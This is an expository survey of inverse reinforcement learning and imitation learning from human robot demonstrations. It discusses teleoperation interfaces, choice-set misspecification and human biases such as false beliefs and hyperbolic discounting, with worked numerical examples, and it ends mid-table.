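Differences between operators affect the robots that learn from them. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study known as robomimic, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 50 demonstrations per task from each of six people: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. They then trained separate policies to copy each pair.

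On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a rod, plain behavioural cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time with the experienced pair's data and 22.0% with the inexperienced pair's. A policy with a memory of earlier observations did better, at 66.0% and 39.3%. Combining the two pairs' data lowered plain cloning's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised that of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%, so poor demonstrations can still be useful with some learning methods.

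Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps partly because a person's next action may depend on what they have just done and on the device they are holding, as well as on what is in front of them. This complicates IRL, because its usual behavioural models make the action depend only on the present state. Under such a model, an operator who moves cautiously after overshooting the rod appears to be following a different policy.

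Practice also changes the data. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, people did well with the game controller from the start, while their success rate with the leader arm began slightly lower and settled at around 80% after 10 to 20 attempts. A dataset that includes the first attempts therefore mixes two levels of skill from the same person, and fitting a single value of β to all of it would average them.

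The effect of poor demonstrations is harder to isolate when the robot itself is poorly suited to the task. Liu and colleagues found that, for the hands that were hard to teleoperate for hammering, the resulting policies succeeded at most 20% of the time. Poor demonstrations may partly explain this, but an oversized hand with a weak grip would struggle with a hammer under any policy.

### Whether large datasets have removed the limit

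A large company could afford to pay people to give a million short pick-and-place demonstrations. At 38 demonstrations per person-hour, this would take about 26,000 person-hours, or 13 people working for a year. The same number of hammer demonstrations with the Allegro hand would take about 139,000 hours of collection, or nearly 70 working years.

Researchers disagree about how reliably more data helps. Rayyan and colleagues point to evidence that policies learned by imitation improve predictably as the number of demonstrations grows. In their 2025 survey, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues write that robot learning has not yet shown a scaling law as dependable as those for language and vision, largely because physical data costs so much. In 2026, Dyna Robotics published a report on its model Dyna-2 titled "A 1-million-hour scaling law for world-action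 models". Lee and colleagues list Dyna-2 among the models that learn from human video, so its scale does not reflect teleoperation alone.

Even so, models trained on large datasets still need new demonstrations. According to Rayyan and colleagues, leading open models such as π, GR00T and DreamZero need them for each new kind of robot, so the robots' users have to do part of the work. Lee and colleagues further trained π0.5, a large pretrained model, on 200 teleoperated demonstrations of four pick-and-place tasks. On two robots, it then succeeded at those tasks 47% and 70% of the time. On seven tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robots, such as pouring and brushing, it succeeded 3% and 1% of the time.

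Zhang and colleagues found that the performance of a pretrained version of GR00T depended similarly on the number of demonstrations. Its average score was 0.26 out of 1 with ten demonstrations per task and 0.51 with twenty. Pretraining on a large dataset may well reduce the number of demonstrations a new task requires, but on these robots it did not bring that number close to zero.

These models copy behaviour and don't infer a reward, so their success is weak evidence about whether scale solves the problems of IRL. In principle an IRL algorithm could use the same recordings, and Abbeel and Ng's bound suggests it may need fewer of them. But a detour that does little harm in a copied policy can mislead an IRL algorithm, which treats it as evidence of what the operator wanted. Pooling recordings from thousands of operators and several kinds of device makes this worse, unless the behavioural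 model accounts for how each device limits its user. More recordings from the same environments would not remove reward ambiguity either.

### Recording people without the robot

Teleoperation is slow because the person has to work through the robot, so several groups have recorded demonstrations without it. One option is a handheld gripper with the same fingers as the robot's, which a person carries around and uses directly. The person feels the object and needs no training in robotics.

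In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) point out that such a recording contains no robot commands, because no robot was used, and that the person may move in ways the robot can't, for example too quickly. Rayyan and colleagues add that the cameras are usually on the wrist and so miss much of the scene.

Takahashi and colleagues deal with both losses by first letting the robot follow random paths and learning two models from the result. One model takes two successive positions and estimates the command that would move the robot from the first to the second. The other takes a position and a command and predicts where the robot would end up. Running a demonstration through both models shows whether the robot could have followed it. The score for each step is the average, over three coordinates of position and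 three of rotation, of

exp( −|predicted − demonstrated| / σ )

where σ sets how large an error counts as serious. A coordinate that the robot would match exactly scores 1, and one that it would miss by σ scores 0.37. The handle vibrates when the person exceeds the robot's limits, and a coloured display afterwards shows which parts of the motion were infeasible. In tests with 15 participants and two tasks, policies performed more than 3.2 times as well as those trained without this feedback. The price is that people no longer move quite naturally, since they are adapting to the robot again.

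Si and colleagues' exoskeleton makes finger movements easier to transfer because its joints match the robot's, but it doesn't record robot commands either. The researchers reconstructed feasible motions in simulation, then used reinforcement learning with a reward they wrote themselves: 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With only 9 to 15 demonstrations per task, the real robot succeeded at least half the time on six of seven tasks. For a task with a clear test of success, writing the reward may therefore be easier than inferring it. But such a reward doesn't specify how to do the task. During training, some policies took shortcuts or moved unrealistically fast, and the researchers had to add rules to stop them.

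Ordinary video of human hands is the cheapest source of demonstrations, but it loses the most information. It shows a human arm where the robot's own should be. Finger positions have to be estimated from the image, and even a perfect estimate would not show how firmly the person is gripping. Lee and colleagues address these gaps with RoboTryOn, which edits the person out of the video. One model replaces the human hand with a robot hand in selected frames, and a second fills in the motion between them. A third, trained on teleoperated recordings, then estimates the joint commands that would produce the motion in the edited video.

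The researchers checked the estimated commands by replaying them in a simulated copy of each scene. The replayed commands completed the task 70% of the time, compared with 35% for commands retargeted directly from the person's hand. A policy trained on 100 edited videos per task, which took 1.9 person-hours to film, succeeded in 52% of trials on real pick-and-place tasks. A policy trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task, which took 5.3 person-hours to collect, succeeded in 47%. On the seven tasks without robot demonstrations, adding the edited videos raised success from 3% to 73% on one robot and from 1% to 47% on the other.

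Using video saves person-hours, but fewer than it appears, because the count leaves out the robot recordings used to train RoboTryOn on how the robots look and move. These included 6.3 hours from the team's own two robots, which would have taken between 21 and 27 person-hours to collect at the paper's rates, so the method saves labor overall only when it is used for many tasks. Editing a 15-second video also takes about 12 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The method is also limited by what the robot recordings contain. No policy opened an air fryer with the more complex hand, partly because the teleoperated data included none of the fine finger movement that the task requires.

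Human video could be more useful for inferring a reward than for copying. If the reward depends only on where objects end up, the learner can score a video without knowing any robot commands. Zhang and colleagues describe research that extracts reward functions from human videos in this way, though it requires software that recognises objects reliably. The behavioural model must then account for the strengths and discomforts of the human hand. Someone may pick up a hot mug by the handle to avoid a burn, and a robot with rubber grippers could wrongly infer that handles are valuable in themselves. Asking people which of two robot motions they prefer would avoid both the need to steer the robot and the mismatch between bodies, but it requires motions to show them.

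## How a limited control interface distorts the recovered reward

An operator who can't make a robot do what they want has to demonstrate something else. Under the usual behavioural models, IRL then infers a reward that treats this substitute as what the operator preferred.

Whether this inference is right depends on the choice set, meaning the trajectories the demonstrator could have produced. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it into the Boltzmann model. The probability of a demonstration ξ is

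P(ξ | R, C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)), summing over all trajectories ξ′ in the choice set C

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory. The numerator depends on what the person did and the denominator on what they could have done instead. If someone compares two trajectories on a screen, C contains exactly those two. For a demonstration, nobody writes C down, so the learner has to assume it. IRL methods traditionally assume that it contains every trajectory the robot can follow.

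Economists face the same problem when they infer tastes from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined which deductibles households chose for car collision insurance. For more than three in four households, the model could explain the choice only if the household had chosen from just some of the deductibles on offer.

### The coffee example with a joystick

In the coffee example, path A took 1 unit of time and spilled 1 unit of coffee, while path B took 2 units of time and spilled nothing. Suppose the person must steer the robot with a joystick that can't hold the cup level, so path B is no longer possible. The person minds spills a lot (w = 3), but the best path they can demonstrate is A.

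A robot that still assumes a choice between A and B will misinterpret demonstrations of A. As in the original example, one demonstration lowers its belief in w = 3 from 50% to 16%, and three lower it to 0.7%. More demonstrations strengthen the error because the robot wrongly treats each one as a choice of A over B.

The error also changes what the robot does. The robot can hold the cup level by itself, and before any demonstration it would have taken path B. After one demonstration, the average weight on spills is 0.90, so path A scores −1.90 and path B scores −2. The robot therefore takes path A and spills the coffee, which is a worse result for the person than if they had given no demonstration.

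Suppose the only other path the person could have chosen was C, which takes 1 unit of time and spills 2 units of coffee. Then A was the careful option, and a robot that has this information draws the opposite conclusion from the same demonstration.

| Choice set the robot assumes | Belief in w = 3 after one demonstration of A | After three |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16% | 0.7% |
| A, B and C | 21% | 1.8% |
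| A only | 50% | 50% |
| A and C (correct) | 60% | 78% |

Lowering the confidence parameter β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.1, one demonstration lowers the belief only to 47%, but 38 demonstrations lower it to 0.7%.

Sometimes designers know an interface's limits because they imposed them. In *Q-OIL* (2026), participants could move a simulated gripper in three directions and open or close it, but could not rotate it. The researchers chose this restriction so that people could more easily intervene in time. A learner could account for it by excluding every trajectory that rotates the gripper from the choice set. The choice set may still include trajectories that a particular person can't perform, since people using the same joystick differ in skill, strength and steadiness.

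### Which errors are mild and which are catastrophic

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) tested what happens when the assumed choice set is wrong. They sorted the errors by how the assumed set differs from the real one and by whether the person could have shown the best trajectory in the two sets combined.

The tests used four simulated 20 × 20 grids containing lava. The reward depended on reaching a goal, touching lava and the number of steps taken. For each class of error, the researchers drew 24 random pairs of real and assumed choice sets. A simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in the real set, and the robot inferred a reward using the assumed set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the real set, so it is negative when assuming the wrong set improves the result.

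| Class | Assumed choice set | Could the person show the best trajectory? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds impossible options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds impossible options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the regret from such errors averages to zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the person would give the same demonstration from either set.

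Maximum regret was 24.7 for class B3, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed choice set left out the other route and included shorter ones with less lava. This made the demonstration the worst trajectory in the set, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

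The joystick can produce this error. A robot that assumes the person chose between A and B includes an impossible option and omits an available one, and the demonstrated option is the worse of the two it considers. Adding C moves the error into class B2 but raises the robot's belief in w = 3 only from 16% to 21%.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. They acknowledge that random choice sets are not realistic. This matters for teleoperation because A2 requires that the person could have shown the best trajectory, and the interface often prevents this. When it does, a large set leads to B2, which has higher average regret.

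Limited attention can also shrink a choice set. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

### Assuming that the person can do less

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, instead advise underestimating what the person could have done. They compare the worst cases for a perfectly rational person. If the set of trajectories the robot assumes the person could produce is too large, it may include one that the person would have preferred but could not produce, and the robot can become certain of a wrong reward. If the set is too small, in the worst case it contains only the demonstration. Every reward explains that demonstration equally well, so the robot learns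 nothing.

Freedman and colleagues' results are more compatible with this than their advice suggests. If a person shows the best trajectory they can, and the assumed set contains only trajectories they could have produced, the error is always in class A1, with an average regret of 0.04. The regret is low because the set contains nothing impossible for the person, not because it is small. The set of A and B is the same size as the set of A and C but does far worse.

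The papers also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set of options makes the robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found it underconfident in class A2. The proof assumes the human is perfectly rational, in which case an extra option can only rule rewards out. With a finite β, an extra option can also weaken the evidence, as when adding C to A and B moved the belief from 16% back to 21%.

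With a finite β, underestimating the operator's options is also no longer guaranteed to be harmless. Suppose a skilled operator hardly minds spills and chooses A over B because it is quicker. A robot that assumes only A and C were possible will still raise its belief in w = 3 to 60%. It will then take path B, which lowers this operator's reward by 0.5 units. The opposite mistake lowers the reward of a person who does mind spills by 2 units, so underestimating is safer in this example, but different numbers could make it the worse mistake.

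This approach requires a set of trajectories that the person could have produced. People who are trying to teach well rarely demonstrate the worst of these, so the robot is unlikely to see the full set by waiting for demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that with two possible trajectories and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Economists have tried building choice sets from past choices. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, call a combination of observed choices a "sufficient set" if it lies within the true choice set. Guevara, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objects that the survey is imprecise about an earlier theorem the method relies on.

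Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration, on the assumption that anyone who managed the demonstration could also have managed a sloppier version. They add small random deformations, reduce the number of joystick commands, or hold the commands steadier. To find a version with fewer commands, the algorithm chooses the inputs U that minimise

‖ ξ − g(U) ‖² + λ ‖U‖₁²

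where g(U) is the trajectory the inputs produce, ‖U‖₁ is their total size, and λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours less input over staying close to the demonstration. In the coffee task, a sloppier version would usually spill more, so it plays the part of path C.

In a test of this, ten students used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint arm. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks, and in every task something prevented them from showing the desired motion. The arm had to rotate to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but the students could control only the gripper's position. Random noise disturbed the arm while they stacked a marker. When they carried coffee, moving the arm across the table tilted the cup.

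Bayesian IRL with the traditional choice set learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. The new method recovered more accurate reward weights and had lower regret than both Bayesian IRL and a version that used only random deformations. The students also rated it significantly higher (p < 0.01). But the interface was the obstacle in all three tasks, and the study did not include people who wanted exactly what they showed, for whom underestimating the choice set could do harm. The method also has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

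*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), a later method from the same laboratory, applies a related idea to copying demonstrated actions. The learner can replace each demonstrated action with another within a distance Δ if this makes the policy simpler and more consistent. A larger Δ allows for less skilled teachers, but the policy can depart further from what they demonstrated. If the joystick forces the demonstrated action to be more than Δ away from the intended one, the learner can't recover the intended action.

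### Letting the robot find a faster way

Another approach is to ignore how the person moved and infer only how close each state is to the goal. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed this kind of method, LfCD-GRIP, in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. It is meant for people who know the task and do the best their interface allows, and it assumes that they reach the right goal, even if by a slow or roundabout route.

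The method trains a neural network f to estimate proximity to the goal. If a demonstration reaches the goal at step T, the target for the state at step t is

f(sₜ) = δ^(T − t)

With δ = 0.95, a state 30 steps from the goal has a proximity of 0.21, and one 10 steps away has a proximity of 0.60. The reward for a step is the increase in proximity, f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ), so it doesn't depend on which action produced the step. These rewards add up to the difference between the final and initial proximity, whatever the route. Discounting then favours the faster route, because it yields the same total sooner.

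An earlier version of this idea assigned zero proximity to unfamiliar states the robot visited, which made new shortcuts look worthless. LfCD-GRIP first estimates which states have reliable proximity estimates. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off, and counts the estimate as reliable if the results vary no more than they do for demonstrated states. When the robot leaves familiar states and later returns to them, the method fills in proximity values for the states in between.

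Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route at a state 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it 5 steps later at a state 10 steps from the goal. The method labels the four states in between as 26, 22, 18 and 14 steps away, so their proximities rise from 0.26 to 0.49. The robot now receives as much reward for the 5-step shortcut as for the 20 demonstrated steps it replaces. Early in training, however, the method sets most of these values to zero because its first estimates are unreliable. Without this precaution, the robot failed to learn a simulated picking task.

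In a grid where the robot could move diagonally but the demonstrator could not, the demonstration took 32 steps and LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2, close to the optimum of 24. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, demonstrations averaged 264 steps and LfCD-GRIP averaged 103. The earlier proximity method achieved 113 there, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress and only a little from filling in the values.

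Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, the WidowX 250s. People gave 550 demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved the gripper along one axis at a time. The robot practised in simulation, where it could move along all three axes at once, and the researchers then transferred the policy to the real arm. It picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds. The paper describes this as ten times faster, but these times give a factor of about eight. The task was simple. The gripper always pointed down, the cube started in one of three places, and the robot only had to grasp it and lift it slightly.

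### When a shortcut discards something the person wanted

Picking up a cube is a good test of speed, but unlike many tasks, it includes no preference about how the arm should move. The experiments in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combine a goal position with a preferred way of reaching it, such as staying close to the table, keeping a cup upright or not passing above a laptop. The arm ends up in the same place whether it passes over the laptop or goes around it. If the robot tries the direct route and rejoins the demonstrated one beyond the laptop, LfCD-GRIP will count the states above the laptop as progress.

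Other researchers interpret the same detour in the opposite way. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the robot already knows what the demonstrator is trying to minimize, such as the length of the trajectory. If a near-optimal demonstrator passes up a much better route by that measure, the route must break some rule, and the algorithm uses such routes to work out which areas are unsafe. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) likewise start from a known reward and look for the constraints that best explain the demonstrations.

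Chou and colleagues' method requires the robot to know the demonstrator's control limits. Without that knowledge, the algorithm could infer from an L-shaped path drawn with a one-axis joystick that an empty stretch of table is forbidden. LfCD-GRIP can make the opposite mistake, because it would cut the corner even if a laptop were standing there. The path alone doesn't show whether the demonstrator was avoiding an obstacle or was limited by the joystick.

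Slowness is ambiguous too. Some of it comes from the interface, but some seems to help the robot succeed. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran one kind of imitation policy at double speed on 11 simulated tasks, and its average success fell from 77% to 69%. When they instead trained it on demonstrations sped up mainly where the actions varied, success rose to 82% and the robot was 2.1 times as fast. They treat consistent actions as a sign that a movement needs precision. But a joystick that forces everyone around the same corner would also make actions consistent, so this test can't fully separate the person's intentions from the effects of the interface.

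Progress rewards have a related weakness. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that time-based labels assume steady progress over time, though careful alignment may take a while with little visible change. A robot has to distinguish such slow but useful work from making no progress. LfCD-GRIP could therefore treat a pause to let a full cup settle as a delay to remove.

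Written instructions can resolve some of these ambiguities. The reward model in *Robometer* (2026) measures progress against an instruction, so it can reward moving away from an object when the task requires it. In a coffee-making test, its estimate rose steadily with a detailed instruction but stalled or sometimes fell with a brief one. Someone therefore has to think to mention the laptop. *KnowDemo* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to separate the required conditions in a human video from the variations that are allowed. Its checks can confirm that a new motion meets those conditions, but not that the person intended them.

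A second interface can provide better evidence, just as moving the walls of a maze helped with reward ambiguity. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) applies this idea to speed by learning from demonstrators who make similar motions faster. On 120 simulated tasks, the resulting policy succeeded more often than one sped up uniformly by the same factor.

In the coffee example, the person could give a second demonstration by carrying the cup by hand, which makes all three paths available. If the robot is given both choice sets, it assigns w = 3 a probability of 60% after the joystick demonstration. That probability rises to 83% if the person then takes path B by hand and falls to 29% if they take path A again. But someone who needs an assistive robot arm because they can't carry a cup may be able to demonstrate only with the joystick.

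## Random mistakes and systematic biases in the demonstrator

A person carrying the coffee by hand can take any path, but may not take the one that suits them best. They might slip, misjudge the paths in the same way every day, or have a good reason that the robot cannot represent. A single demonstration looks the same in all these cases, so the robot draws the same conclusion from it.

### Three people who take the short path

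Suppose three people in the coffee example all mind spills a lot (w = 3) and choose with β = 1, as the robot assumes. The first makes only random mistakes, taking path A, which is quick but spills coffee, 12% of the time. The second wrongly believes that path B, the dry one, takes 5 units of time instead of 2. The third knows how long path B takes, but the path passes a meeting room, and this person would give up 3 units of reward to avoid disturbing the people inside. The robot's reward has no feature for disturbing people.

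| The person | Ten typical demonstrations | Robot's belief in w = 3 | Better path for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips now and then | 9 of B, 1 of A | 99.7% | B |
| Believes that B takes 5 units of time | 3 of B, 7 of A | 0.01% | B |
| Wants to avoid the meeting room | 3 of B, 7 of A | 0.01% | A |

Slips average out because the Boltzmann formula predicts how often they happen. One demonstration of path A lowers the robot's belief in w = 3, but nine demonstrations of path B outweigh it. A false belief, however, changes how often the person takes each path. The person with the false belief takes path A 73% of the time, which is much closer to the 62% that the formula predicts for w = 0.5 than to the 12% it predicts for w = 3. More demonstrations therefore make the robot more confident in the wrong weight. If the robot's model accounted for the false belief, the same ten demonstrations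 would raise its belief in w = 3 to 99%.

The person with the false belief and the person avoiding the meeting room produce identical data, because believing a path is 3 units longer affects the choice as much as finding it 3 units less pleasant. The robot can't distinguish them from more demonstrations of this choice, yet it should take path B for the person with the false belief and path A for the person avoiding the meeting room. A robot that has settled on w = 0.5 takes path A for both, which is right for the second person only by luck. In a building with no meeting room, it would spill that person's coffee too.

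### Low confidence as a sign of an omitted feature

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to detect when a feature is missing. Many methods fix β in advance, but this one infers it together with the reward weights. If no combination of the known features explains a demonstration, the person looks almost random under every combination, and the estimate of β is low. Because behaviour alone can't separate β from the scale of the weights, the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1.

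Their robot had features for efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. A computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible led to the correct weights and the highest β. A person's demonstration of the same goal also led to the correct weights, but with a lower β. Another perfect computer-generated demonstration aimed to keep the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

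The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm by hand as it carried coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights, as it should.

The method failed when the omitted feature resembled a known one. When the person started in a different place, some paths that avoided their body also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person was protecting the laptop. Other paths in the same test passed close to the laptop, and including them lowered the confidence. A badly defined feature caused the opposite problem. The robot scored closeness to the table by adding up distances along the whole trajectory, so the best motion was to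 drop to the tabletop at once, then slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their natural movement looked like noise. A single demonstration often left the goal unclear, though it was clear from all 12 together.

A robot with low confidence can stop and ask, or disregard what it can't explain. In another study, 12 people pushed a moving arm to correct it. Estimating β and holding it constant worked equally well when the robot had a feature for what they were correcting. When it had no such feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret. The robot still didn't learn what the person wanted, but it changed fewer things that were already right.

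A low β doesn't show whether the cause is an omitted feature, a clumsy demonstrator or a bias. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake an omitted feature for slight noise, especially if it considers a wide range of rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about learning from people's feedback, objects that discounting all the evidence from a situation in which people are often biased wastes the responses of people who avoided the bias.

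### When impatience looks like indifference

Biased choices can also look perfectly consistent. Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of θ in five steps, and the true θ is 10. On reflection they would rather wait, but in the moment they halve the value of a reward for each step of delay. The later reward then feels like 10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31, so they take the 1.

An IRL method that assumes an optimal person with a discount of 0.99 calculates the later reward's value as 0.99⁵ × θ, or 0.951θ. Since the person turned it down, the method infers that θ is below 1/0.951, or 1.05. Estimating β would not reveal the error, because the person makes the same choice every time, which fits a low θ and a high β. With the correct discount, the choice shows only that θ is below 32.

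Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes the learner less confident in its wrong conclusion but doesn't correct it. Suppose the learner considers θ = 10 and θ = 0.5 equally likely and sets β = 1. After one choice, it gives θ = 10 a probability of 0.03% if it assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and 48% if it assumes 0.5. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays the error, because the probability still falls below 0.5% after ten choices.

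The person would have been better off giving no demonstration. Before the demonstration, the average θ is 5.25, so a robot acting for the person with a discount of 0.99 would wait for the later reward. Afterwards, the robot takes the earlier reward of 1, and the person loses about 8.5 units. Much smaller errors in the discount can also matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very mild errors in a behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

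### False beliefs and missing information

Some people plan well but are wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated such a person on a 7 × 7 grid by scrambling the four direction buttons, so that "left" might move the person down. The person pressed the buttons that would have led to the goal if the labels had been right. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward when it used the buttons' real effects, but learned an accurate one when it used an estimate of the person's beliefs about those effects.

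To estimate these beliefs, the researchers observed the person attempting tasks for which the researchers knew the rewards. One task isn't enough, because any button press could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to that task's goal. Observing tasks with different goals rules this out. The approach requires some situations in which the researchers already know what the person wants.

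Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The beliefs that best explained their actions matched a slower version of the game. When software replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, the players' success rate rose significantly.

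The software helped each player using beliefs estimated from earlier players, and a separate estimate from each player's own data gave the same result. This is good evidence that the errors were systematic, since random slips would not produce the same false belief in person after person. But the study with these players tested assistance, and only the experiments with simulated people tested whether knowing the beliefs improves the inferred reward.

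People can also lack information that the learner has. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed might conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different reward. A learner watching someone repeatedly forget and reset their passwords might infer that the person intends to keep resetting them.

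Steinhardt and Evans also warn about what counts as an action. Besides actions that the person could not have taken, as with the joystick, they consider a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Labeling this as an ordinary action assumes that reflexes reveal what people value, which philosophers and neuroscientists might dispute.

### Temptation and procrastination

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict this behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values. The paper models such conflicts with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means a more impatient person. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 now. But they prefer $110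 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. The exponential discounting in standard IRL never causes such reversals.

A person who doesn't foresee the reversal might set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and go in. Someone who does foresee it might take a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for both kinds of person and infers their preferences, beliefs, discounting and random errors together. The model also allows for other explanations of the detour. For example, the person may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on the longer route was closed.

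The researchers tested the model on three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting favoured the doughnut shop and had to treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The model roughly matches human judgement here, but neither result is far from an even split. The trips were invented, so there was no real person whose preferences could show which answer was correct.

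Procrastination can mislead IRL about what a person wants for as long as the delay lasts. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and benefits slightly from finishing earlier. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, standard IRL assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person finished it on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it began, because the model could account for the whole sequence only as random error. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

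Even a correct model of discounting may not be enough to identify a person's reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for a later benefit. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Standard IRL could infer from this that they enjoy buying memberships.

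Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward to identify the best policy. It is also unclear what "best" means for someone whose preferences change. If someone joins a gym wanting to exercise but later wants to go home instead, a designer has to decide whether a robot should encourage them to exercise or let them leave.

Testing how well a model predicts behaviour may not expose these errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions, and a model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may do worse. One objection is that the way someone works would reveal their goal. Steinhardt and Evans reply that simple models have sometimes predicted better than ones designed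 to capture the underlying mechanism. For example, language models that treated text as a sequence of words outperformed ones built on grammar.

### Modelling limited attention and planning

Researchers have built similar models by hand for other human limits. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road. In a simple simulation, the driver gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for hitting a traffic cone and a penalty of 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a strong tendency to overlook ice drives straight over it and risks hitting the parked cars. If a learner assumes the driver saw the ice, it may infer that the driver hardly minds a collision.

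The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated each driver's biases from 125 trajectories. They recovered a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually attended to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. A later test used real road scenes recorded by Waymo, but the drivers were still simulated.

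Some evidence from real people suggests that explicit models of human limits can help. Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate how much planning a person does before acting. Their models did at least as well as Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what people meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. The estimated amount of planning also correlated with players' skill. Chess is an easier case than most because the learner is given the players' goal, which is to win.

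### Comparing biases in simulation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight kinds of error by changing one formula. The formula is the Bellman update, which a planner applies repeatedly to work out how valuable each state is:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

A rational planner considers each action, averages the reward and future value over the possible next states, and keeps the best result. Each bias alters one part of this calculation.

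| Part | Change | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
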